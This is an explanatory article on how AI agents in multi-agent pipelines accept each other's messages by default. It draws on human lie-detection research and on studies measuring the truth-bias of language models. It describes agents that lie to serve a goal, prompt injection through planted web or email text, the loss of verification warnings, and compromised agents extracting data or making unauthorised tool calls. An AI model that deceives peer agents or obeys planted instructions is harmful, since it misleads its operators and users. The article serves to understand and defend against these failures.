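# Default trust between AI agents that pass information to one another

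## How AI agents pass information to one another, and where trust enters

Default trust between AI agents arises in software where several language models work on one task and read each other's output. One model accepts and acts on what another has written without evaluating whether the text might be false or hostile. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people also mostly believe what others tell them, because the possibility of deception does not come to mind. Among agents, much of this trust comes from how the software passes text between them.

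### Agents and their context

A language model takes in text and produces text. To do anything else, it has to write a call to a tool, such as a search engine or a payment service. The surrounding software executes the call and usually returns the result to the model as more text. An agent here means a language model with a role, a task and often tools, which acts over several steps. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, counts any component that answers a prompt as an agent, while other authors require tools, planning, or some control over what happens next. Weber also points out that the prompt defines the agent and that the model behind it is in principle interchangeable. Two agents in a system may well be the same model with different instructions.

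Beyond what it learned in training, a model can use only what is in its context window, a stretch of text with a maximum length. The window holds the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), a record of what has happened so far, and the task at hand. In a long job, the record fills most of the window. *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* (Lin, 2025) lists chat history, tool outputs, external documents and the model's own intermediate reasoning among the things that accumulate. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes the same problem in programming, where every file and every abandoned line of thought stays in the window, slowing responses and raising the cost. In an Anthropic research system that the developer Simon Willison wrote about, the limit was 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the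 software cut off anything beyond that.

One of the main reasons to divide work among agents is the limited space in each agent's context window. A second agent can read dozens of files in its own window and return a single paragraph, which is all that is added to the first agent's window. Agents can also work in parallel, and a developer can restrict each one's tools so that, for example, an agent that reviews code cannot alter it. But an agent that receives only a paragraph about files it has not read does not see the evidence behind that paragraph.

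### Handoffs and three arrangements

A handoff is the point at which one agent's output passes to the next. Agents that feed one another this way form a pipeline, and each is a peer agent to the others, as opposed to a user, a document or a tool. Some developers use "handoff" more narrowly. In OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a handoff moves control of the conversation to a specialist, while a manager that consults a specialist but keeps control of the reply is using "agents as tools". Both count as handoffs here because text passes from one agent to another in each case.

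In the simplest arrangement, a chain, the result of one model call goes into the prompt of the next. The order may be fixed in advance, or an agent may choose its successor, as when a customer-support agent passes a conversation to a refund agent. How much text is passed on depends on the framework, the software library developers use to build such systems. In OpenAI's framework, as described in *Handoffs*, the new agent receives the entire previous conversation unless the developer writes a filter. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, documented in *Multi Agent*, has a similar default but removes system messages because one agent's standing instructions easily confuse another. A framework may pass on more than a developer expects. In a forum post, *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*, a user of Google's agent framework had arranged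 to pass on selected data but found that the framework also added the previous agent's whole output.

In a second arrangement, a central agent called the orchestrator splits the task, writes a prompt for each subagent and collects the results. In Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, an ordinary subagent starts with its own system prompt, the orchestrator's prompt, its tool definitions and usually a file of project instructions. It doesn't receive the orchestrator's conversation or the results of the orchestrator's tool calls, so the prompt has to include any file path or earlier decision it needs. (A "fork" is the exception, because it copies the whole conversation.) The subagent returns only its final message, which the orchestrator may summarise before a user reads it. Weber reports that centrally controlled designs dominated in 2025, though the evidence is published case studies from a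 single framework platform.

Agents can also discuss a question as a group, reading one another's answers and revising their own, often over several rounds. Weber mentions shared blackboards, voting and auctions as ways for such a group to coordinate without central control. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) describes a mixed form in which a mathematics agent, a science agent and a coding agent each receive an orchestrator's feedback and their peers' output. In a group, a claim can return to the agent that first made it after two or three others have reworded it, and the text may not show that this apparent agreement has a single origin.

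### A company filing and four agents

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four AI agents for financial analysis. A researcher extracts figures from a company's filing with the US securities regulator, an analyst computes ratios and year-on-year changes, a writer turns these into a short report, and a reviewer approves it. Each agent after the first receives only the previous agent's text.

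| Agent | Task | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Extract the figures | The question and the filing | (nothing withheld) |
| Analyst | Compute ratios and changes | The researcher's text | The filing |
| Writer | Draft the report | The analyst's text | The filing; the researcher's text |
| Reviewer | Check and approve | The draft | The filing; the researcher's and analyst's texts |

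Suppose the filing lists the company's cost of goods sold as $63.1 billion, but the researcher writes $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to compute an 8.3% increase. The writer reports this as "significant cost headwinds" and attributes it to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer can check only whether the draft is internally consistent. It is, so the reviewer approves it as well-structured analysis.

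After the first step, every agent did its assigned job. But a human reader who learns that a reviewer approved the report will assume that someone compared the figures with the filing. The four roles also need not be independent, since Singh and Pawar ran them all on one model with a different system prompt for each.

An orchestrator could manage the same work. It would receive each agent's final message and decide what to tell the next agent. It could also send the filing to the reviewer, but the filing would then be read twice. If the agents worked in a group discussion instead, all four would see the $71.2 billion figure at the same time.

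### What a message carries, and what can be wrong with it

A message between agents can carry a claim ("costs were $71.2 billion"), an instruction ("compute the ratios from these figures") or a request for information ("what was last year's figure?"). Many carry more than one. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for attaching proof to agents' messages, gives the example of an agent that instructs another to refund $120 on an order and makes three claims meant to justify the refund.

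Default trust means something different for claims, instructions and requests for information. The receiver uses a claim as a premise without considering whether it is false. It carries out an instruction without considering whether the sender had the authority to give it, or whether the instruction still matches what the user wanted. It answers a request for information without considering whether the sender should have the answer, so a compromised agent could extract private data from its peers.

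Most failures are honest errors, in which the sender misreads a table or makes up a number without meaning to mislead anyone. These errors affect instructions as much as claims. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) points out that a user's request reaches the agent that finally acts only after several models have rewritten it, and any rewrite can drop or weaken a requirement even without an adversary. If the user asked the four agents to exclude discontinued operations, and the researcher's text omits that condition, the analyst will compute the wrong ratio from correct figures.

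Leaving out a single word can introduce an error. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) describes a handoff in which a planning agent's assertion that an action is authorised is initially marked "UNVERIFIED". A summary then shortens it to "this action is authorized", dropping the warning. Hu calls this verification-status laundering and notes that it can happen by accident or by design.

An agent lies when it has the truth available, in its context or from training, and states something false because the receiver's acceptance would serve a goal. Whether a language model can intend anything in the human sense is disputed, but this behaviour is distinct enough to need its own name, and some safeguards against tampering do not prevent it. For example, a digital signature proves who sent a message but not whether it is true, so a lying agent that signs with its own key "signs its own lie", as *PCM*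 observes.

Planted text is text that somebody outside the system puts into a web page, email or document that an agent will read. If the agent follows that text as an instruction against its operator's wishes, the attack is a prompt injection. Planted text can also be a false claim that the agent passes on as a finding. An agent that relays such material is not lying. It may have no information that contradicts the text, or the text may have redirected it altogether.

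From the message "Costs were $71.2 billion" alone, the analyst cannot tell whether the researcher misread the filing, misreported it on purpose or copied the number from a doctored web page. Comparing the number with the filing would show that it is wrong in all three cases. Correcting it may be enough after an honest error, but a lying or hijacked researcher may also send false information in later messages.

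### Why acceptance is the default

Agents can end up trusting one another without any developer deciding that they should. *Position* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system as having a trust management component, which determines whether an agent should accept an incoming message into its context. The paper adds that most existing frameworks let agents act on messages without verifying them. Without trust management, the text of any incoming message joins the user's request, the documents and the tool results in one context, and the model continues from there. The model can still object, but only if something in the context gives it grounds to, and the analyst's context contains no filing.

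According to Microsoft's *autogen agentchat.messages*, each message in the AutoGen framework must name the agent that sent it and can carry further metadata. AutoGen then converts the message into a "UserMessage" for the model, the same type used for a human user's words. The sender's name identifies the last agent to handle a claim, but not where the claim came from or how well it is supported. According to Singh and Pawar, chains in common frameworks, including AutoGen, pass on neither a claim's provenance (where it originated and what has been done to it since) nor a confidence score. As a result, Cao and Dou (2026) write in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, once a claim has been through several agents, it is hard to tell what an earlier agent supplied from what a later one added. Their alternative is to send each claim with its support status,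 source, evidence and transmission history.

Instructions passed between agents lack a check on authority. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined the default configurations of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, running the first and inspecting the code of the other two. They found no built-in control over whether an agent was entitled to take an action, so an agent under an attacker's control could make tool calls outside its task. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill this gap. Still, none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and all three leave authorisation to the developer.

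Developers can add checks, and some defaults have begun to change. Weber says that guardrail agents, which inspect other agents' inputs and outputs and block those that break a rule, can be added to any of the arrangements. Recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Code scan a subagent's final message before the orchestrator reads it. The scan disarms text that imitates the software's own control tags or the start of a new conversation turn, and it adds a warning line when it finds such a tag or a mention of permission settings. It never removes or rewords what the subagent wrote. The scan checks for text that resembles an instruction, so it would not catch a wrong cost figure.

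### Measuring acceptance

Four measures describe how a receiver treats true and false messages. In an invented example, an evaluator takes 100 messages from the researcher, 90 of them true, and asks the analyst to judge each one.

| | Judged true | Judged false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True messages | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| False messages | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

- The **base rate** is the share of messages that are in fact true, here 90%, or in fact false, here 10%.
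- **Truth-bias** is the share of all messages that the receiver judges true, whatever their actual truth: 88 of 100, or 88%.
- **Truth accuracy** is the share of true messages judged true: 81 of 90, or 90%.
- **Lie accuracy** is the share of false messages judged false: 3 of 10, or 30%. Despite the name, it covers honest errors here as well as lies.

The nine true messages that the analyst rejected are false alarms, and they outnumber the three falsehoods it caught. Overall accuracy depends on the base rate:

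overall accuracy = (share true × truth accuracy) + (share false × lie accuracy)

In the table, this gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. An analyst that accepted every message would score 0.90. If half the messages were false and the original analyst's two accuracies stayed the same, it would score 0.60, and accepting every message would score 0.50. The original analyst's truth-bias would also fall from 88% to 80% without any change in the analyst. Truth-bias figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the base rates are similar.

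All of these except the base rate also depend on someone asking the receiver whether a message is true, and asking suggests that it might be false. In ordinary operation nobody asks, so an analyst that would call the $71.2 billion figure doubtful if questioned may still divide by it when its task is to compute a ratio.

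## What research on human lie detection found

Truth-default theory grew out of experiments in which people tried to distinguish lies from truths. They did badly, and they tended to believe what they were told even when the experimenter had warned them about lies. Levine at first attributed this tendency to lazy thinking, but he now considers it useful. His theory explains why people believe by default, what makes them stop, and how they catch lies when they do.

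### The truth-default and truth-bias

Levine, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, describes people as honest unless they have a reason not to be, and as believing others unless something triggers suspicion. He says this serves people well because communication could not work without it, and because most people are honest most of the time, so those who believe others are usually right. In his essay *When to believe lies*, Levine imagines a world where nobody could take a statement on trust. People would have to assess every piece of information before using it, and would "bog down in uncertainty".

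The claim that lies are rare rests largely on surveys. When a representative sample of 1,000 Americans was asked how many lies they had told in the previous 24 hours, the most common answer was zero, and a small group of prolific liars accounted for most of the reported lies. These are self-reports, and people who lie often may not report their lies accurately. Still, later surveys in Britain and the Netherlands found the same pattern.

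The theory is about honesty, and Levine counts a message as honest, even if it is wrong, when the sender has no purpose, intention or awareness of misleading anyone. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) give the example of a politician who believes a patently false statement. A fact-checker can rate the statement false, but the politician has not lied. By this definition, the researcher agent in the financial-analysis chain sent an honest message when it got the cost figure wrong. The accuracy figures in this literature measure how well people catch deceit and are much weaker evidence of how well they catch mistakes.

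The truth-default is a state of mind in which the possibility of deception has not come up, or has come up and then faded for lack of evidence. Truth-bias is measured by how often a person judges others to be honest. Somebody who reads a colleague's email and acts on it is in the truth-default. A juror who thinks hard about each witness and still believes most of them is truth-biased, but is not in the truth-default because the court has asked for a decision on who is telling the truth.

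Levine expects truth-bias to be much higher outside the laboratory than inside it, because asking people about honesty raises doubt. He originally meant to call his theory "Truth Bias Theory" but changed the name at a colleague's suggestion, partly because "bias" sounds like a fault.

### The 54% result

In a typical experiment, researchers have some people lie and others tell the truth, then ask judges to say which is which. Half of the messages are usually lies, so a judge who guesses will be right 50% of the time. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges assessed 4,435 senders. It excluded studies in which the judges were trained, used special equipment or already knew the sender.

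On average, the judges were right about 54% of the time (53.46% when larger studies count for more), but they were much better at identifying truths than lies. In the 207 groups of judges for which Bond and DePaulo could measure the two separately, judges correctly identified 61.34% of truths and 47.55% of lies. Random guessing would have identified 50% of the lies. The judges called about 57% of all messages true.

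The gap between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies is called the veracity effect. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine credits the idea to Hee Sun Park and attributes the effect to truth-bias, since a judge who says "true" more often than "false" will get more of the truths right. He also warns that overall accuracy depends on the proportion of lies, so a figure from an experiment in which half the statements are lies does not carry over to a setting with few lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, calls the even split "ubiquitous" in this research.

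The 54% reflects some real ability. Bond and DePaulo estimated that truths appear more honest than lies by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, a larger effect than about 60% of those in social psychology that they used for comparison. This ability would be useful over thousands of messages, but it is almost no help in judging a single one.

Judges who saw a video without sound were also worse at detecting lies than judges who could hear the sender or only read a transcript. Accuracy did not differ significantly between transcripts, audio recordings and video with sound. Bond and DePaulo suggest that judges watching silent video have little to go on except a stereotype of liars as nervous and tormented. AI agents usually exchange only text, and the transcript result suggests that being unable to see or hear the sender does little in itself to hinder lie detection.

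### When nobody asks

All of these judges knew they were judging honesty. People seldom have that prompt in ordinary life, and Levine (2021) argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that without it they detect almost no lies as they happen. His favourite example is the use of confederates in many psychology experiments, where research assistants pose as ordinary participants. The real participants almost never suspect them, and Levine describes their accuracy at spotting this lie as "near zero, not 54%".

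To catch a lie in the moment, a listener must first consider that it might be one. A listener who never does so accepts everything, and therefore judges every true statement correctly and misses every lie. Someone forced to choose between "true" and "false" will catch some lies by luck.

The confederate example is only an experimenter's observation, but David Clare, working with Levine, tested the idea more directly. Participants heard true and false statements, some plausible and some not, either face to face or on video. Some listed their thoughts before anyone had mentioned honesty, and others judged honesty first. In the unprompted groups, fewer than 5% of participants wrote anything about honesty or deception. The real figure could be higher, since people may not write down every doubt, but it would have to be many times higher for the laboratory's 47.55% to be a fair guide to everyday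 lie detection.

### What a warning does

If people miss lies because they do not consider that someone might be lying, warning them should help. Steve McCornack and Levine tested this in 1990 by telling some participants that the person they were judging might deceive them. The warning reduced truth-bias, but even the most suspicious group judged more messages true than false. Levine reports never finding the opposite bias in his own data.

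Rachel Kim and Levine repeated the experiment in 2011. The veracity effect was known by then, so they measured accuracy on truths and lies separately. Suspicion raised accuracy on lies, lowered it on truths, and left overall accuracy about the same. Warned judges said "lie" more often but were no better at telling lies from truths, and about half of their extra accusations were wrong.

Bond and DePaulo found the same trade-off across the whole literature. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to reject more of the truths (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths had a correlation of −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that studies differ mainly in how ready judges were to say "lie", and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths.

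Some studies of suspicion don't fit this pattern. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) review several that found little or no effect on accuracy, and one in which suspicion made experts less accurate but not novices. They point out that studies that measured accuracy on truths and lies together could easily have missed opposite effects on the two. The balance between gains and losses also depends on the even split between truths and lies. If nearly all messages are honest, the same warning will cause far more false alarms than correct detections.

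### Why demeanour misleads

Warned judges get little useful information because most of them attend to how the sender behaves. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, distinguishes cues, demeanour, content and context, which other researchers often lump together. A cue is a specific behaviour that an observer can count or time, such as looking away or using a certain pronoun. Demeanour is the overall impression that many such behaviours create together, such as confidence or friendliness. Content is the meaning of what the person says, and context is what a listener has to know to understand it. For example, the number of details in a story is a cue, but whether those details fit with what else is known is a matter of content.

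The number of details is also probably the best documented cue to deception, with liars giving fewer on average. In *Cues and Cue Theories*, Levine puts the difference at between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation, and compares it to the gap between scoring 53% and 55% in a lie-detection experiment. That is enough to make money over a long series of bets, but it doesn't help with one particular statement, because memory, attention and the passage of time also affect how much detail a person gives. Levine, for example, has no visual memory and cannot describe what he has seen in any detail, even when he is trying to be honest.

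Demeanour is a weak cue to lying, and it misleads judges in a consistent way. Some people seem honest and others do not, and this has little to do with whether they are lying. Nearly every judge is right about senders whose manner matches the facts, and wrong about smooth liars and awkward honest people. Levine cites research suggesting that observers may mistake autistic adults for liars. Over a large set of senders, the correct and incorrect judgements nearly cancel out. He attributes the few points of accuracy above 50% to a small number of very bad liars who give themselves away.

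*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) used four meta-analyses to compare two explanations for why people detect lies poorly: they rely on the wrong cues, or there are hardly any good ones. Street (2015), in *ALIED*, reads the results as support for the second. People say they watch for cues such as eye contact, but their judgments follow the more informative cues available, and even those carry little information. If so, training people to look for better cues can add only a little.

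### What works better

Outside the laboratory, people rarely catch lies by watching the liar. "How people really detect lies", a 2002 study by Park, Levine and colleagues, found that most lies came to light afterwards, through a confession or evidence that contradicted what the person had said. The standard experiment rules out both, because judges see only a short clip of a stranger and can't check anything. Its 54% accuracy rate therefore shows only how well people detect lies by watching the liar.

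When experimenters let people use evidence, accuracy rises a good deal:

- Blair, Levine and Shaw gave judges background about a crime, such as where it happened and what the thief took. Accuracy improved substantially over a series of ten studies. Street adds that the method worked only if the judges had encouragement to attend to the background.
- In a 2013 study by Bond and colleagues, judges who knew what incentive each speaker had were almost always right. When they could also see how the speakers behaved, their accuracy fell to just under 80%.
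- In a study of people who might have cheated, experts who could question them freely were right more than 90% of the time.

The incentive in the 2013 study perfectly predicted who was lying, which it seldom does elsewhere, and the experts were trying to find out one definite thing about each person. These results show how much decisive evidence can help, not how accurate a careful listener will usually be. Still, the judges in the 2013 study did worse when they had more to look at, because they let the speakers' manner sway them when they already had all the evidence they needed.

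The experts did well because they asked questions that drew out useful information. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers are more likely to believe someone who has answered questions than someone who gave the same account unquestioned, but their accuracy does not improve. Badly chosen questions can push accuracy below chance. Levine advises interviewers to investigate before they interview, because someone who already knows the background can ask for details that are worth checking. He made the same point to the journalist Anderson (2015) in *Putting the detective work in lie detection*, adding that the internet lets anyone do a little "detective work".

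Levine distinguishes two ways of examining content: coherence, which is whether a statement is consistent with itself, and correspondence, which is whether it agrees with outside evidence or with what the listener already knows. Correspondence is generally the better guide, since a competent liar or an honestly mistaken person can also give a consistent account. The reviewer in the four-agent chain could test only coherence, while a comparison with the filing would have tested correspondence. Such a comparison also catches honest errors, which a sender's manner can't reveal because the sender believes the wrong figure.

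### What triggers suspicion

People do not normally check a statement until something has made them wonder about it. Levine lists five kinds of trigger:

- The sender appears to have a motive to deceive.
- The sender's behaviour seems dishonest.
- The message contradicts itself.
- The message conflicts with something that the receiver knows.
- A third party warns that the sender may be deceptive.

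In Levine's account, a receiver crosses two thresholds before deciding that a message is a lie. A strong enough trigger takes the receiver over the first, into suspicion, and the receiver starts looking for evidence. The receiver crosses the second only after finding enough of it. Suspicion is uncomfortable to maintain, so a receiver who finds nothing eventually goes back to believing the message. A trigger may come long after the message, when the receiver has already acted on it.

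Some of the clearest evidence on what triggers suspicion concerns motive. Levine and colleagues found that people almost always believe a confession, because nobody has an obvious reason to confess falsely, but more often doubt a denial. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, Schemmel, Steinhagen and colleagues (2020) gave 300 participants a woman's statement accusing a coworker of sexual assault. They wrote three versions, with more or fewer of the features that psychologists associate with real memories, such as unusual details and spontaneous corrections. Some participants first read that she might want revenge on the man for getting a promotion ahead of her, some read that she had no such motive, and some read nothing about motives.

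When no motive for lying was suggested, at least 82% of participants judged the statement true, whichever version they had read. When one was suggested, the figure fell to about 50% for the two poorer versions, while the best version remained as credible as before. All the groups noticed the differences in quality. When Schemmel and colleagues asked them to rate the statements on detail and vividness, even participants who had no reason for suspicion gave the poorer versions lower marks, but they did not treat the weaknesses as grounds for doubt. The statement was invented, so the study cannot show whether the suspicious participants judged more accurately. It does show that people can have relevant information and not use it until something else gives them a reason to doubt.

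Markowitz and colleagues cite research in which even the fact that a speaker was a well-known politician was not enough to make people consider whether the speaker was telling the truth. They suggest that published fact-checks can provide the missing trigger for the public, as a kind of third-party warning that includes the evidence.

### Rival accounts

In Street's adaptive lie detector account, people have no default. Street distinguishes information about the particular statement, such as a confession or a contradiction, from information about statements in general, such as "most people tell the truth" or "salespeople often lie to me". When the statement itself offers little evidence, people rely on what they know of the situation. Truth-bias is then an informed guess, and in a setting where people expect lies, they should guess that a statement is false.

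There is evidence for this. Police officers, who expect suspects to lie to them, lean towards disbelief. In an experiment by Street and Daniel Richardson, participants who could answer "unsure" showed less truth-bias than those who had to choose, which suggests that some "true" verdicts are guesses. In one study, suspicious participants called about as many statements lies when they were distracted as when they were not. If belief were automatic and doubt took effort, distraction should have made them call fewer statements lies.

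Street also objects that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended. If anything that ends belief can count as a trigger after the fact, the theory is hard to refute. This criticism is fair, and Levine's later work answers it only in part. His 2021 paper leaves the list open but makes predictions that could fail. For example, it predicts that unprompted listeners will miss nearly every lie, and that careful thought will improve accuracy only when the content of a message gives listeners something to evaluate.

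Much of Street's evidence comes from people whom an experimenter had asked for a verdict or made suspicious, so it bears more on truth-bias than on the truth-default. Levine's and Street's accounts could both be right if people do not think about deception in ordinary conversation but make an informed guess when asked. As lies become more common, Levine predicts that accuracy will fall because people go on believing, while Street predicts that it will rise if people know that lying is common. Street advises judges to say they are unsure when they have no good evidence about the particular statement.

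Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, that assess how competent and well-meaning a source is and how well a claim fits with what the listener already believes. On this view, people never trust blindly, because they always do some checking in the background. Street cites their work to argue against a fixed default of belief, along with studies in which four-year-olds used good evidence about a statement when they had it, instead of believing everything.

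Levine can reply that people who notice a contradiction with known facts are responding to one of his triggers. But to notice it, they must already have made some comparison between the message and what they know, which is close to what Sperber and Mercier mean by vigilance. How much of this comparison happens before suspicion arises is still disputed. Clare's thought lists cannot settle it, because people may be unaware of having checked a message if they found nothing wrong with it.

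Stel and colleagues concluded that distrust makes people worse at detecting lies. They distinguish distrust, in which a person already expects the worst, from suspicion, in which a person is uncertain about someone's motives and looks for information. In their first study, 93 students watched eight videos of people who denied stealing $100, half of them truthfully. The experimenters had some students narrow their eyes while watching, to induce distrust without mentioning it, and had others open their eyes wide, to induce trust. The distrustful students rated the truth-tellers as more deceitful than the liars, by 0.89 standard deviations. In a second study the difference was 2.09 standard deviations. Stel and colleagues attribute this partly to deliberate thinking, which leads people to rely on false beliefs about how liars behave.

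Levine agrees that distrust makes people worse at recognising honesty, but does not accept that false cues explain accuracy far below chance. Looking away and blinking are almost unrelated to whether someone is lying, so a judge who relies on them should score near chance. He suspects that the videos happened to include too many awkward truth-tellers and smooth liars, which is a real risk with eight clips. In their reply, *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) restate the finding that distrust made participants less accurate, partly because of false cues. Levine's argument seems stronger. Hundreds of earlier results put accuracy slightly above chance, and two studies with few senders are not enough to show that distrust makes people wrong more often than right.

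In *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025) found no link between how much people trust others and how many statements they judge true, across three studies with 679 participants. Such a link would be expected if belief came from a trusting character. In the first study, 265 people in the UK reported how much they trusted others, and later judged 37 statements whose truth was hard to determine, such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature". The more trusting participants expected fewer people to lie to them, but they did not mark more statements as true. The result was the same when the researchers added social cues or set the statements in a courtroom.

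Bertram and colleagues also cite a large replication in which more trusting people showed a stronger truth-bias but were no more accurate. That study tested deception detection, whereas a bare statement about alcohol gives readers no particular person to trust. Participants in the first study marked only about 19 of the 37 statements as true, so they showed little bias towards belief that a trusting character could strengthen. As in most of this research, they were also asked to judge whether statements were true. The 2025 result counts against the idea that trusting people are generally credulous, but it leaves open whether they are slower to start doubting when nobody has asked them to.

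## How readily language models judge statements to be true

Researchers have given language models much the same lie-detection test that psychologists give people. The first models tested answered "truthful" almost every time. Among later models, truth-bias varies too widely between models and prompts to be summarized in a single figure.

### From near-total belief to wide variation

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024), people and early chatbots made nearly 1,000 judgements in total about whether statements were true. Depending on the prompt, people called 59–64% of the statements true and the chatbots called 67–99% true. People were right 50–53% of the time. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reprints more detailed figures from that experiment. With a neutral question, the chatbots caught about 1% of the lies, while people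 caught 39%. When the prompt mentioned possible deception, the chatbots still caught only about 5%. When it stated that half of the statements were lies, they caught 45%, but their accuracy on true statements fell from nearly 100% to 78%.

Barkett and colleagues then ran a larger test of their own. Eight models each judged the same 200 hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half fake, under three prompts, which makes 4,800 judgements. The neutral prompt asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. The warning prompt said that the text might be deceptive. The base-rate prompt said, correctly, that half of the texts were deceptive. The results for three of the models show how far apart they were:

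| Model | Prompt | Truth-bias | Truth accuracy | Lie accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Neutral | 94.5% | 99% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | Warning | 93% | 98% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | Base rate | 85% | 97% | 27% |
| o3 | Neutral | 57.5% | 75% | 59% |
| o3 | Warning | 49.5% | 74% | 75% |
| o3 | Base rate | 56.5% | 74% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Neutral | 66.5% | 86% | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Warning | 29% | 39% | 80% |
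| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Base rate | 39% | 52% | 74% |

GPT-4.1 judged nearly every statement to be true, whatever the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same trade-off as people who are warned, but its overall accuracy also dropped, from 69.5% to 59.5%. Only o3 benefited from the warning with almost no downside. Its overall accuracy was 74.5%, far above the roughly 54% typical of people.

OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Barkett and colleagues paired three such models with non-reasoning models from the same companies. Averaged over the three prompts, truth-bias was 59% for the reasoning models and 71% for the others. The researchers suggest that the extra steps interrupt a default tendency to believe. They also describe the reasoning models as more truth-biased than people, although 59% is at the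 bottom of the human range that Markowitz and Hancock found.

Some results weaken the case that reasoning reduces truth-bias. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 called 92.5% of the reviews true under the neutral prompt, while the same company's non-reasoning V3 called 60% true. The averages also leave out two of the eight models: o4-mini, a reasoning model that called 94% of the reviews true under the neutral prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older non-reasoning model that called 53% true. With both included, average truth-bias over the three prompts is about 67% for reasoning models and 64% for non-reasoning ones, so the difference reverses slightly. Reasoning may have helped o3, but the study gives little reason to expect it to help models in general.

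The reviews are also a narrow test. They come from a collection published in 2011, so the models may have been trained on them. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is too small to matter, a claim that outsiders would find hard to verify.

### How setting and prompt reverse the bias

A model may judge one kind of statement to be mostly true and another to be mostly false. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports twelve studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, judged recordings of people. When the speakers described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7% of them to be honest and was right 57.7% of the time, its best result. When the speakers answered questions about whether they had cheated, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. The paper's preprint calls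 this a "guilt bias" towards people who deny a transgression.

*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a university news article about the same research, reports that in one study the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. A judge with those two accuracies would score 53% if half of the speakers were lying, but only 26% if nine in ten were honest. This explains why the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic, on interviews that people judge with more than 70% accuracy. Higley counts over 19,000 "AI participants", but all of them were one model playing different characters, so the results are weak evidence about other models.

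A later experiment included newer models and varied the prompt more systematically. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models judge 700 statements, and each prompt set out the principles of one of seven theories of deception. In half of the runs, the models also received passages from that theory's literature. The models were right in 54.6% of their 39,200 judgements, and the extra passages made no difference to accuracy.

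The theory in the prompt changed how often the models called statements true. With truth-default theory, they called 88.1% of statements true. With the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details others could check, they called only 32.2% true. Accuracy varied far less, from 50.9% to 58.8%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when they lacked useful evidence, but did not help them find such evidence.

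Truth-bias also depended on the kind of statement. The next table shows truth-bias under three of the theories, without the extra passages, for three of the five sets of statements. Leakage theory holds that a liar's behaviour reveals hidden emotions. The theory of details and complications holds that honest accounts contain more of both.

| Theory in the prompt | Hotel reviews | Opinions about friends | Interviews about cheating |
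|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | 98.1% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| Leakage theory | 83.0% | 66.1% | 24.8% |
| Details and complications | 50.4% | 40.5% | 51.6% |
| *Share actually honest* | *50%* | *50%* | *84%* |

When the prompt included leakage theory, the same four models believed most hotel reviews and disbelieved most people who denied cheating, although the interviews contained far more honest statements than the reviews. The models seem to have guessed from the situation, as people do in Street's account, and guessed badly. About 59% of the statements across all five sets were honest, so a judge that called every statement true would have been more accurate than the models were on average.

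Every run included theory, so the experiment cannot show how these models answer a plain question. The newest models it tested as judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, are also much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The Claude model was the most accurate of the four and the most truth-biased.

Asking a model to reason step by step can also shift its bias. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) found that models given a simple prompt tended to judge texts truthful, but smaller models asked to reason step by step tended to judge them deceptive. With one prompt, a model scored respectably on one measure only because it labelled every text deceptive. The larger models, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, showed a truth-bias under every type of prompt, which made them more consistent than the smaller models,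 but they were hardly more accurate.

### Whether text holds a usable cue

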